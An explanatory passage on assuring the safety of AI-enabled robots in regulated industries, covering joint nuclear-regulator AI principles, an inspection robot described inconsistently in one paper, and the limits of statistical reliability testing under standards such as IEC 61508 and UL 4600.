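In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for artificial intelligence. As *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes them, they call for:

- assurance in proportion to the robot's autonomy and the consequences of a failure;
- a modular design with restricted connections between AI and the rest of the system;
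- clear ways for people to understand the robot and intervene;
- monitoring and control of changes throughout the robot's life;
- safety documents that engineers keep up to date.

The paper argues that its inspection robot fits these principles, but it describes the robot inconsistently. In the discussion of the principles, the robot withdraws immediately from high radiation, whereas in the models it halts where it is. A regulator would need to know which the robot actually does before judging the design.

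Littlewood and Wright also note that the UK nuclear industry would not accept any failure in a final test, whatever failure rate the results implied. They cite a British defence standard that suggested combining a proof with statistical testing.

Standards or regulations require assurance cases in the car, rail, nuclear, defence, and oil and gas industries, according to Diemert and colleagues. Practitioners use UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a checklist. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, has four safety integrity levels, with stricter requirements for more serious risks. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest level, though it notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. The same work quotes another standard that gives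 no guidance on predicting reliability from data about software development, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

One participant in Diemert and colleagues' study complained that standards require an assurance case without explaining how to assess confidence in it. Before testing begins, the rover's engineer should therefore agree with the regulator on the acceptable failure rate, the confidence required and what happens if a trial fails.
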